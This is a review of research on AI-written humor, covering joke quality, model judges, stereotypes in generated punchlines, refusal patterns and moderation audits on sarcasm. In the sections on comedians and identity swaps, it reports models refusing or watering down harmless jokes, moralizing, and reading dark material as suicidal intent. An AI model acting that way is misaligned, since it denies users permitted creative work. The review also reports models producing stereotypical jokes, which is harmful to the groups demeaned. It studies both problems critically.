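Kim and Chilton tried to improve the writing itself by adding steps that comedians describe in their books. Their system, HumorSkills, writes captions for Instagram pictures in the style of Generation Z, people now roughly in their teens and twenties. GPT-4o first describes the picture in detail, including anything odd in it. It then lists ten familiar conflicts the picture could stand for, such as a bad breakup or a group project in which one student does nothing. A GPT-3.5 model trained on 80 popular Instagram captions writes 15 captions about the picture itself and 15 that use the conflicts. Finally, a version of GPT-4o trained to judge this kind of humor picks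 the best five.

One picture shows a man spraying water from a hose while an excavator does the actual demolition. In a caption about the picture itself, the joke is that he earns eight dollars an hour to wet some bricks. Another caption, which uses a conflict, reads, "Me mopping up my last relationship."

Thirty-two people rated captions for 20 pictures. The captions for each picture came from HumorSkills, from GPT-4o with a simple prompt (five captions), and from Instagram (the five comments with the most votes). The raters didn't know that AI had written any of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Instagram comments averaged 2.35, HumorSkills 2.27 and plain GPT-4o 2.06, so HumorSkills's added steps closed about three-quarters of the gap between plain GPT-4o and the comments. The difference between HumorSkills and the comments just missed statistical significance. That doesn't prove they were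 equally funny, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the comments' lead had an upper limit of 0.16 points.

The human captions had an advantage because Instagram users had already picked them from many others. lmfaoooo's developers note that unfiltered AI jokes are often compared with human jokes selected in this way. HumorSkills partly offset this advantage by choosing five captions from 30. All the average ratings were low, however, and even the most popular human captions fell short of a 3, which meant "somewhat funny."

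HumorSkills wrote the highest-rated caption in the study (3.62), for a photo of a man whose head looked square: "minecraft character looking ahh." The joke depends on knowing a video game with blocky characters and a piece of slang, both familiar to this audience. For a photo of a man smoking during a race, HumorSkills wrote a caption about racing to the hospital, which scored 2.52. An Instagram comment that he was "playing on max difficulty" scored 3.14. Kim and Chilton suggest that the hospital joke was too dark to seem benign.

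The study doesn't show which step helped. The conflicts might have helped by connecting the picture to the audience's own lives, but most of the improvement might have come from the 80 training captions, which taught the model how this audience writes. In tests without human captions, HumorSkills also beat plain GPT-4o on ordinary snapshots (2.19 to 1.90) and museum art (2.18 to 2.00).

Sakabe and colleagues also had their Japanese raters score *oogiri* answers written by models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers averaged 1.80 out of 4 for funniness, GPT-4.1's 1.62 and Claude Sonnet 4's 1.50. All three scored above the human answers with the fewest votes (1.23), but below those with an average number of votes (1.91) and well below the most popular ones (2.56). Selection affects this comparison too, since each model gave a single answer while the most popular human answers had received more votes than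 many others.

The models trailed the most popular answers more on empathy than on any other quality the raters scored separately. One prompt asked for something to say while tearing up a coupon. GPT-4.1 answered, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" The popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" Anyone who has been to a funeral can see which norm that remark breaks. GPT-4.1's answer is also unexpected, but it is hard to imagine anyone thinking it. It scored 1.25 for empathy and 0.75 for funniness, compared with 3.00 and 2.00 for the human answer.

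### Letting a model be the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A model judge may disagree with human raters, as it did in Sakabe and colleagues' study. GPT-4.1 gave the three models' answers average scores of 2.79 to 2.95, higher than the 2.64 it gave the most popular human answers. The Japanese raters had rated the models' answers below those of an average player.

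Sakabe and colleagues call this self-preference, but GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's answers slightly above its own, so it seems to favor the kind of joke that models write. This fits Fettach and colleagues' finding that models agree with one another about what is funny more than they agree with people. Models learn from similar text, so whatever leads one model to write a certain joke may also lead another to rate it highly.

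Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, make the best case for model judges. They had nine models write jokes for the contest's 300 English test items and 400 prompts of their own. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then judged every pair of jokes written for the same item or prompt. Ajayi and Mitra had found that no model judged humor reliably by default. Some favored jokes by related models, and others favored longer jokes. They therefore had Llama analyze each pair using categories based on Attardo and Raskin's knowledge resources, and swapped the order of the jokes across comparisons.

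GPT-5 came first, winning 84 percent of its comparisons on each set of prompts. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, chose the same winner as Llama in 83 percent of all comparisons. On each set of prompts, the two judges' rankings differed on only two of the 36 pairs of models. Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, so it evidently wasn't favoring itself.

Two model judges could agree because they share a bias, so Ajayi and Mitra also had three people judge 90 pairs of jokes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 between any two people and from 0.43 to 0.46 between Llama and each person. On these pairs, Llama therefore agreed with each person about as well as another person did. The two model judges still agreed with each other more, at 0.51. These differences are uncertain because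 the comparison used only three people and 90 selected pairs.

Sakabe and colleagues' results can be reconciled with these because *HumorRank* compares models only with other models. A judge that overrates everything models write could still put them in the right order, but its rankings would be misleading if some of the jokes came from people.

A bigger problem arises when researchers train a model on a judge's choices and then have the same judge evaluate it. Ajayi and Mitra's model, HumorGen, came third on their own prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it is far smaller than most of its rivals. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) explain in *HumorGen* that they had other models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, had Llama 3.3 70B rank them, and trained HumorGen on the top ten for each prompt. The model had therefore learned from 12,000 jokes that its judge had ranked highly.

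HumorGen may still be funny. Qwen also ranked it highly, so it hadn't just learned Llama's peculiarities. But if both judges favor jokes that people don't, training on one judge's choices will raise the other's scores too. Having many people choose directly between HumorGen's jokes and Gemini's would be more convincing.

### One reader who didn't laugh

Votes between two jokes don't show whether either one made anybody laugh. *LaughBench*, a 2026 blog post, tests models by whether their new jokes make its author laugh, and none did. Jokes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, the newest models he tried, occasionally made him smile, which he took as a sign of progress. He argues that laughter is a fairly objective measure because people either laugh at a joke or they don't, whereas they can talk themselves into admiring a bad poem.

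This is one person's report, and he knew that the jokes came from AI. He didn't test himself on new jokes by people, which may also seldom make him laugh when he reads them alone at a screen. When a reader asked which jokes had made him smile, he couldn't remember. Both companies have since released newer models. Still, his report is compatible with the contest results, because a joke can win every vote without making anyone laugh.

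A commenter on the post finds models funnier when they slip a witty line into ordinary writing than when someone asks them for a joke, and laughed out loud at one such line. If this is common, contests that request jokes may understate how funny models can be. A requested joke has to supply its own context, while a remark in the middle of a conversation can build on what both sides have just said.

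### What strangers' votes leave out

A well-rated joke about a headline shows that its writer knew what many readers know about the news and what kind of joke they tend to like. The writer doesn't need to know anything about a particular listener. The fisherman's remark about a productive day would do badly in such a contest, because the voters haven't seen the empty bucket. *HumorSkills* (Kim and Chilton, 2026), an updated account of their study, acknowledges that most everyday humor draws on what friends know about one another, such as their quirks and embarrassing moments.

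Ratings of written jokes also leave out timing and delivery. Kim and Chilton describe a study by Winters and Van der Stockt (2025) of live improvised comedy, in which audiences liked GPT-4's jokes almost as much as the comedians' own. But the comedians chose which of GPT-4's jokes to use and performed them. They could see the room and judge when to speak, so they still did much of the work of reading the audience.

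Researchers could test whether a model can write for particular listeners by having it write jokes on the same subject for two audiences. It might write one joke about the raffled Hummer for the congregation and another for people who never go to church. Members of both groups would rate both jokes without knowing which one the model wrote for them. General skill at writing jokes might be enough to please everyone with both, but if each group preferred its own joke, the model must have used some information about how the two audiences differ.

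## Offensive jokes and overcautious ones

A joke about the raffled Hummer can fail with the congregation because it hurts them or because it is too timid to be funny. In both cases the writer has misjudged whether these listeners will find the broken norm harmless. A model can make the same mistake, writing jokes that demean people when it underestimates the harm and refusing or watering down jokes that nobody would have minded when it overestimates it.

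### Do harmful jokes score as funnier?

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, looked for offensive humor by having models finish jokes that began innocently. They took jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes and used a classifier to find the stereotypical ones. They cut off the punchlines and threw out any setup that was stereotypical by itself. Six open models (three sizes of OLMo 2, two Mistral models and Llama 3.1 8B) were told to make the whole joke funny, and each wrote five punchlines for each of 10,000 innocuous setups. One model finished a setup with a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

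The researchers scored humor, stereotypes and toxicity separately. A program trained on Reddit votes rated how funny each joke was, and two classifiers checked for stereotypes and toxicity. A model judge also rated all three on three-point scales. For each setup, Dogra and colleagues kept the punchline with the highest humor score, as a developer who cared only about funniness might. These were the average humor scores at each level of harm:

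| Level of harm | Stereotypes | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Subtle or mild | 0.869 | 0.863 |
| Strong or severe | 0.891 | 0.900 |

The most harmful jokes scored about 7 percent higher than the harmless ones on both measures. The abstract's figures of 10 to 21 percent seem to describe the largest gains by individual models. The difference was bigger with the model judge, which rated 81 percent of the strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69 percent of those without stereotypes. Jokes with subtle stereotypes did no better than those without (68 percent).

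The models also wrote punchlines in the style of 50 famous comedians, from Bob Hope to Sarah Silverman. This raised the share of jokes that the classifier labeled stereotypical from 54.9 to 59.1 percent, but the share labeled stereotypical by the model judge barely changed (57.8 to 58.7 percent). Toxicity rose by about five percentage points on both measures. Some of these comedians are known for edgy material, so the models may have just imitated them well.

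Telling two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive" had a limited effect. Stereotypical jokes fell from 61 to 52 percent for OLMo 2 13B and from 61 to 44 percent for Ministral 8B, but toxic jokes fell by only one or two percentage points. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humor is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes and isn't just a style they adopt when asked.

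### Entropy and surprisal

If humor depends on incongruity, harmful punchlines might score well because they are less expected. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible token a probability, so researchers can measure how expected a punchline was. Let *pᵢ*(*v*) be the probability of token *v* at position *i* of a punchline with *n* tokens, and let *yᵢ* be the token that actually appears there. Dogra and colleagues calculated two averages, entropy (*U*) and surprisal (*S*):

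*U* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*) log *pᵢ*(*v*)

*S* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *pᵢ*(*yᵢ*)

Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, and surprisal is high when the chosen continuation was unlikely. Suppose a model gives "home" a 90 percent chance of coming next and "asleep" a 10 percent chance. The entropy at that position is 0.33 whichever word follows, but the surprisal is 0.11 for "home" and 2.30 for "asleep."

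Average entropy rose from 2.74 for jokes without stereotypes to 2.93 for strongly stereotypical ones. Surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75 for the Mistral and Llama models but fell from 2.83 to 2.76 for the OLMo models. Dogra and colleagues expected safety training to make harmful punchlines less probable, which the OLMo result contradicts. But these changes are small, and stereotypes may be predictable in any text, as the researchers concede. The OLMo training data may also have included some of the original Reddit jokes.

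Toxicity had a clearer pattern. Mildly toxic jokes had higher surprisal (3.19) than harmless jokes (2.63) or severely toxic ones (2.81). The model judge also rated 91 percent of them hilarious, compared with 62 percent of harmless jokes and 83 percent of severely toxic ones. These results fit the idea that jokes work best when they break a norm only slightly, but the ratings came from a model rather than a human audience.

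### How far the result holds

The setups all came from jokes with stereotypical punchlines, so they invited such endings. The 55 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often models produce stereotypes when someone just asks for a joke.

For any one model, the averages in the table compare different setups, because Dogra and colleagues kept only the best-scoring punchline. They argue that comparing several punchlines for the same setup rules out differences between setups, but that would require a comparison within each setup. Some subjects may simply attract both stereotypes and votes. A breakdown for OLMo 2 13B supports this suspicion. Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it scored 0.746, about the same as jokes with religious stereotypes (0.747). Jokes with gender stereotypes scored highest, at 0.780, but those with racial stereotypes scored 0.612, less than jokes unrelated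 to any such group (0.669).

The humor scorer is also a weak predictor of how an audience will respond. According to the 2025 version of *Engagement Undermines Safety*, the scorer's predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the logarithm of a joke's votes, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. If Reddit users like stereotypes, a program trained on their votes will give higher scores to jokes that use them.

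Toxicity is even harder to interpret. The classifier labeled about 71 percent of the ordinary outputs toxic, while the model judge labeled only 35 percent toxic. In a second experiment, on satirical headlines, a model judge labeled about 82 percent of the original serious headlines toxic. It may have labeled them toxic because the news was unpleasant, not because the wording was offensive. That would also explain why an instruction not to offend barely changed the jokes' toxicity scores.

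People had marked each satirical headline as funny or not, which allows a check against human taste. For GPT-4, 8 of the 39 funny headlines (20.5 percent) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the 55 unfunny ones (9.1 percent). Pooling the three models tested gives larger counts, 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 unfunny ones, but the difference could still be due to chance.

People seem to need some violation to laugh, as McGraw and Warren found with the son who snorts his father's ashes, but that story doesn't demean any group. For *CleanComedy*, Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024) trained models on jokes filtered for toxicity, and their jokes were less funny than GPT-4o's. Among the Russian jokes, less toxic ones got lower humor scores, perhaps because raters found them boring. But in English, the filtered jokes written by people scored nearly as well as GPT-4o's. Clean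 jokes can evidently be funny, even if models trained on a limited number of them don't learn to write them well.

A developer who selects jokes by humor score alone will therefore probably get somewhat more stereotypes. The evidence that people would find those jokes funnier is much weaker.

### Comedians who ran into the filters

Overcaution is easiest to see when someone tries to write with a model. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, half at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and half online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience. They gave the models an average of 54.6 on an index of support for creative work, on which 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

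Many participants found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but said they had to supply the funny parts themselves. Six called the output bland or generic, and one compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist."

The comedians also described refusals. One asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion. Another pointed out that the model had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A comedian with dark material said the model stopped helping because it seemed to interpret the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent. Another had to replace "white supremacy" and "terrorist" with other words, and thought this would mostly burden comedians of color, who have more reason to discuss these subjects. By this account, filters meant to protect minorities were keeping minority comedians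 from joking about their own lives.

The workshops are good evidence that these problems occurred, but not of how often they occur. All the participants already used AI in their work. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, had predicted complaints about blandness and censorship and asked about related problems in the discussions. The two monologue requests also differed in more than race and gender, since one was *about* Asian women and the other was *from the perspective of* a white man.

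Blandness and refusals may also have different causes. The comedians said that models have no experiences to draw on and don't know who the audience is, and removing a filter would not fix either problem.

A later survey suggests that refusals have become more of an occasional nuisance. In *Refusal is Not Safety!*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 stand-up comedians from a community that performs in Chinese and English. Of these, 71.1 percent used models to refine and review scripts, 46.7 percent used them for ideas, and 64.4 percent planned to use them more. Among those who used AI, 31.4 percent had run into safety refusals and 5.7 percent ran into them often, probably 11 and 2 people out of 35. The survey supports the earlier finding that comedians prefer to supply the ideas themselves, but doesn't show whether refusals affect minority performers more.

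The problem also affects other kinds of creative writing. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a preliminary study of writing with models, examines model habits such as moralizing and policing the writer's tone, and suggests that safety training may narrow what writers can explore.

### Jokes for the office

A model can make both mistakes on the same test. In *Not All Jokes Land*, Shafiei and Saffari (2025) collected 304 workplace jokes written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two men with industry experience labeled each joke as offensive, mildly inappropriate, neutral or wholesome, and a third settled disagreements. Five models then judged the jokes, but GPT-4o and Claude didn't judge their own.

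The models recognized wholesome jokes much better than offensive ones. On F1, the measure from the pun tests, they averaged 0.84 out of 1 for Claude's wholesome jokes and 0.83 for GPT-4o's, but only 0.32 and 0.26 for the offensive ones. One joke compared deadlines in an Italian office to the speed limit on a Sicilian road. The annotators considered it offensive to Italians, but two models rated it neutral.

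Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.0 on GPT-4o's wholesome jokes and 0 on the neutral ones. The perfect wholesome score means that it classed no neutral joke as wholesome, so it must have rated all 36 neutral jokes as at least mildly inappropriate. Yet its score of 0.11 on offensive jokes means that it correctly identified at most about a quarter of them. Making it uniformly stricter or more lenient would have reduced one of these problems and worsened the other.

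The labels are debatable, however. Whether the Sicilian joke offends anyone surely depends on whether a colleague from Palermo or a manager visiting from abroad tells it, and the test doesn't specify the teller. The test is also small, and the models date from 2024.

### The same joke from a different speaker

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested how much a model's compliance with a request for a joke depends on who is telling the joke and who it is about. They wrote 80 requests for jokes from one kind of person about another, such as a joke from a janitor about a software engineer, and then swapped the two. Half the requests asked for lighthearted jokes and half openly asked for mockery. The study covered 33 identities and five models. GPT-4o judged whether each model had complied, and its judgments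 matched a human annotator's in 97 percent of 1,540 cases.

The table shows how much more often each model refused the request as listed than the reverse, in percentage points:

| Joke from and about | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
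| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

The models were also more willing to write a joke about a group when the speaker belonged to it. Specifying that the speaker was Asian lowered refusals of jokes about Asians by 23 to 36 points for every model except Grok, compared with requests that mentioned no speaker. These models had learned a rough version of the rule the comedians in Edinburgh wanted, that people may joke about themselves.

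It is less clear whether the differences in the table are a fault. Kim and colleagues argue that a model should refuse malicious jokes in both directions. But comedians often distinguish between "punching up" at powerful people and "punching down" at weaker ones, and so do many audiences. A model that mocks the rich more readily than the poor is following a common norm. That norm is a weaker justification for treating people differently when the request is for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle.

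In a second experiment, the joke stayed the same while the identities of the speaker and listener changed. The models read that one person had told another a joke, and classified the speaker's intention as benign, malicious or uncertain. When the joke didn't mention any identity, the models called the intention malicious 46.2 percent of the time if an able-bodied person told it to a disabled person, and 21.4 percent if the roles were reversed. Other jokes targeted a third group. The models called the intention behind jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1 percent of the time when a White person told them to a Black person, and 44.3 percent when the roles were reversed.

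The models rarely chose "uncertain," although they had almost no information about the speakers. A person might also be more suspicious of one speaker than the other, and without human answers to the same questions we can't tell how unusual these judgments are. But when a joke has nothing to do with disability, the fact that the speaker is able-bodied is very weak evidence of malice and shouldn't double the estimate.

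The third experiment varied the setting by having the models write a listener's reply to a joke from a friend, a boss or a subordinate. GPT-4o then scored how well the listener took the joke, from 1 to 5. When the speaker belonged to the more privileged group, the replies GPT-4o wrote averaged 3.9 for a joke from a friend and 3.0 for a joke a subordinate told to a boss. When Kim and colleagues described people by a single trait, the difference between these two settings was 0.6 to 1.2 points across the models, while swapping the identities changed the score by only 0.1 to 0.6. This is a more sensible use of context, since friends do allow each other more. But when the profiles combined ten traits, swapping the identities changed the score by as much as 2.1 points.

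### Can one threshold fix both errors?

The simplest way to control offensive humor is to score each joke for offense and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful jokes but also blocks more harmless ones. Data in *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) show this trade-off. Seven people labeled 3,000 English and Arabic jokes as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. An implicitly harmful joke might have a husband call his wife a treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. AI models then had to separate the harmful jokes from the safe ones.

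The published accuracy and detection rates make it possible to work out how many safe jokes each model flagged. These are the percentages of errors for three models:

| | Implicitly harmful jokes missed | Safe jokes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, Arabic | 8 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, Arabic | 28 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Arabic | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 12 | 8 |

ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, caught nearly all the harmful jokes but also flagged most of the safe ones. Gemini flagged fewer safe jokes but missed more harmful ones. GPT-5.2 made more errors of both kinds in Arabic than in English, so no change of threshold would bring its Arabic results up to the English level without a better understanding of the Arabic jokes. Memes were harder still, and GPT-5.2 missed about half of the implicitly harmful ones in English.

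Better understanding of the text can therefore reduce both errors, but it can't eliminate them. Sharshar and colleagues' guidelines count a joke as harmful if it has sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort. A disabled comedian's joke about her own wheelchair could fall under that rule. If the same words are harmless from her and cruel from a heckler, a filter based only on the words will misclassify one of the two cases. Platforms face the same difficulty when they flag posts that people wrote themselves.

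### Letting the context decide

The alternative is to judge a joke by who is telling it, to whom and where. This follows from benign violation theory, since whether a violation seems harmless depends on the people involved. Mirowski and colleagues favor this approach, and want communities of artists to help decide how models treat offensive language. They suggest training models on each community's own norms instead of one supposedly global standard. A comedy club's audience has chosen to be there, and the comedian is accountable to them for what she says.

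One objection is that a model usually can't verify the context. In Kim and colleagues' study, specifying that the speaker was fat lowered GPT-4o's refusals of jokes about fat people by 45 points. Anyone can type that sentence, and the joke can then reach people who don't know who asked for it. Mirowski and colleagues also raise the point that an AI can't belong to a group, so people may resent a reclaimed slur from a chatbot that they would accept from a friend. A community's norms can also be cruel. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that comedy has been used to attack social groups, and that making a small community responsible for preventing harm is risky.

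Models given some context may also use it badly. The results on malicious intent suggest that they often infer what a person means from their identity, so more details about identity could make their judgments worse. Details about the relationship and the purpose of the joke are more useful, and they don't require users to disclose their race or health.

A model can follow a fixed rule of refusing any request whose stated purpose is to degrade people, whoever makes it, and judge the many other requests by their context. When the context is missing, Kim and colleagues think a model should admit that it is unsure and look for more information. If a writer asks for help with a joke, for example, the model might ask one question about the audience instead of lecturing.

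How strict the model should be also depends on what happens to the joke next. Several of the Edinburgh comedians pointed out that writers go through bad and tasteless drafts before reaching something they would perform, and that they do their own moderating. A poor joke in a private draft does little harm, because the writer reviews it before anyone else sees it. A chatbot that publishes its jokes directly, as Grok did with its posts about football disasters, needs a stricter standard because nobody reviews them first.

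## Audits of moderation systems on sarcasm and satire

Social media platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so they rely heavily on classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless. Sarcasm can cause a classifier to flag a harmless post (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

Suppose people in a small town are arguing online about newcomers from the north. One writes, "Wonderful, more northerners. The streets were getting far too clean." The words are pleasant, but the comment implies that northerners are dirty. Another writes, "'Northerners are ruining this town,' says man on his third northern pastry of the day." This comment contains a hostile generalization, but it mocks the man who says it.

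A classifier that has learned which words usually appear in hateful posts will tend to pass the first comment and flag the second. To get both right, it has to infer whose opinion the words express and what the writer thinks of that opinion, as listeners do in the main theories of irony. An audit can measure how many errors this causes only if the test posts are labeled for sarcasm as well as hate.

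### Sarcastic and plain posts in Turkish

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, did this for 479 posts from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. They looked at discussions of Greeks, of Jews and Israelis, and of refugees and immigrants, and chose titles that seemed likely to attract hostility. The posts cover all four combinations:

- 154 hateful posts without sarcasm
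- 94 hateful sarcastic posts
- 124 harmless posts without sarcasm
- 107 harmless sarcastic posts

One harmless sarcastic post answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do. A hateful sarcastic post, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, calls the Syrians brothers who got tired in the war and should be allowed to enjoy the beach, apparently implying that real refugees wouldn't be there.

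Three native speakers, two of them the researchers, labeled every post independently. For a sarcastic post, they had to work out what the writer meant and then judge whether that meaning was hateful. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled all but five, which they decided by majority vote.

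The researchers tested six systems. For four of them, they trained two fairly small language models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two older Turkish collections, SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues. The other two were GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which received a definition of hate speech but no examples. The published scores make it possible to work out how often each system made each kind of error, in percent:

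| | Hateful posts missed (plain) | Hateful posts missed (sarcastic) | Harmless posts flagged (plain) | Harmless posts flagged (sarcastic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, trained on SU-HS | 21 | 63 | 15 | 14 |
| BERTurk, trained on Mayda | 18 | 60 | 20 | 23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on SU-HS | 33 | 71 | 9 | 9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on Mayda | 35 | 68 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 18 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 24 | 42 | 60 |

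The trained classifiers missed two to three times as many hateful posts when the posts were sarcastic. With one exception, they flagged harmless sarcastic posts about as often as harmless plain ones, so sarcasm mostly helped hateful posts avoid detection. All four missed 41 of the 94 hateful sarcastic posts. The researchers trained each classifier five times with different random starting points, and 23 of these posts went undetected in all 20 runs. Mock praise and implied threats were common among the missed posts.

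GPT-4.1 and Llama caught most of the hateful sarcastic posts but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, often political comments and criticism. GPT-4.1 flagged 82 percent of hateful sarcastic posts and 55 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 27 points. BERTurk trained on SU-HS flagged 37 and 14 percent, a gap of 23 points. On plain posts, the gaps were 73 points for GPT-4.1 and 64 for BERTurk, so both systems lost most of their ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones when the posts were sarcastic. GPT-4.1 caught more of the sarcastic hate mainly because it flagged more sarcastic posts of both kinds, so looking only at the hate caught overstates its advantage. A program that flagged every sarcastic post would have an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1 and 0.62 for Llama.

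The plain posts are a necessary control because the trained classifiers had never seen posts from this site, and unfamiliar slang or topics might have lowered their scores even without any sarcasm. Their F1 scores on the plain posts ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, similar to the 0.68 to 0.87 on test posts from their own training collections. On the sarcastic posts, they scored 0.39 to 0.48.

This control rules out the change of site as the main cause, but the sarcastic posts may also have been vaguer than the plain ones or required more background knowledge. Researchers could isolate the effect of sarcasm better by pairing each sarcastic post with a plain rewrite that states the same opinion.

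### Filters that look for words

Platforms also use commercial filters. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them in 2024, using four existing collections of posts labeled for hate. The table shows the error rates on two of these collections. SBIC consists of real posts and focuses on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open threats. Civil Comments contains longer comments with more explicit hate.

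| | Implicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (SBIC) | Explicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (Civil Comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 25 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Google Natural Language | 22 | 50 | 2 | 58 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53 | 9 | 26 | 17 |
| Microsoft Azure | 42 | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| Perspective | 55 | 22 | 21 | 3 |

All five services missed more implicit than explicit hate. Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from the other two collections and sorted them by apparent cause.

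Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28 percent of misses, depending on the service. This category includes jokes, sarcasm and other indirect ways of demeaning a group, and the audit gives no separate figures for jokes or sarcasm. Another 4 to 9 percent of misses contained positive words, and some of those may have been mock praise.

The false positives had these causes, among others:

- A neutral statement mentioned a group, such as gay people or Muslims (6 to 27 percent of each service's false positives).
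- A comment described a hateful topic without endorsing it (9 to 35 percent).
- A slur appeared in a comment that wasn't hateful (5 to 23 percent).
- Someone objected to hate, sometimes by quoting it (6 to 9 percent).
- Members of a group used a reclaimed slur about themselves (0 to 10 percent).
- A comment contained profanity but no hate (2 to 6 percent).

Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great." The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one collection, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half were hateful.

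Words mattered even more on the streaming site Twitch. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter, by sending more than 107,000 comments into private streams. On its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22 percent of the hateful messages and 16 percent of the harmless ones. On DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool classifiers, it blocked 41 percent of both hateful and harmless messages, no better than chance. On two collections of implicit hate, it caught only 6 to 7 percent of the hateful messages.

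The researchers used a language model to check the errors made by Twitch's AutoMod for swear words. About 90 percent of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed had none, while 73 percent of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked had at least one. The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed messages that had contained no slurs, and AutoMod blocked all of them. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive terms, which Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences on a medium setting and 98.5 percent on the strictest.

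Neither audit labeled posts for sarcasm, so the results show how much the filters depend on keywords but not how well they understand humor. A filter that depends on keywords should miss a hateful joke with no hateful words, such as the comment about clean streets, and wrongly flag a comedian who repeats a heckler's slur. It will also misjudge news reports and politely worded prejudice, which involve no joke, so even perfect handling of sarcasm might fix only a minority of these filters' errors.

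Shukla and colleagues found that general language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod. The Turkish results suggest that a platform that replaced a keyword filter with such a model could still remove many harmless jokes.

### The meme with two buttons

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an independent Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on particular posts. In its rulings, the Board explains in detail how people decide whether something is satire, meaning mockery that criticizes a view or person by imitating or exaggerating it.

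The leading case is the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* (2021). The meme shows a sweating cartoon character who has to choose between two red buttons. A Facebook user replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labeled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

Two moderators reviewed the comment and decided that it broke different rules, one on hate speech and the other on cruelty to victims. After the user appealed, Facebook decided that the hate speech rule applied because the label on the second button described Armenians as terrorists.

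A majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment. They judged the meme as a whole because people normally use this format to expose a contradiction, not to endorse either button. The flag showed that the Turkish government was the target, and the majority knew that the mockery fit the government's public position. The user had also added a thinking-face emoji, which the majority noted is often used sarcastically. They argued that requiring users to label their satire would weaken it.

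A minority thought the user might have agreed with the statements on the buttons. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but not about whether it attacks the Turkish government or the Armenian people. They also faulted the user for an appeal that didn't properly explain the humor. This is a demanding test, since people often understand irony they can't explain.

Facebook's written rules didn't help much. The company had dropped its exception for humor because it couldn't define what people find funny in a way moderators could apply at scale. It kept a narrower, unpublished exception for satire, which covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity intended "to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions," especially on political, religious or social issues. Yet Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023) says the company does not allow hate speech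 "even in the context of satire."

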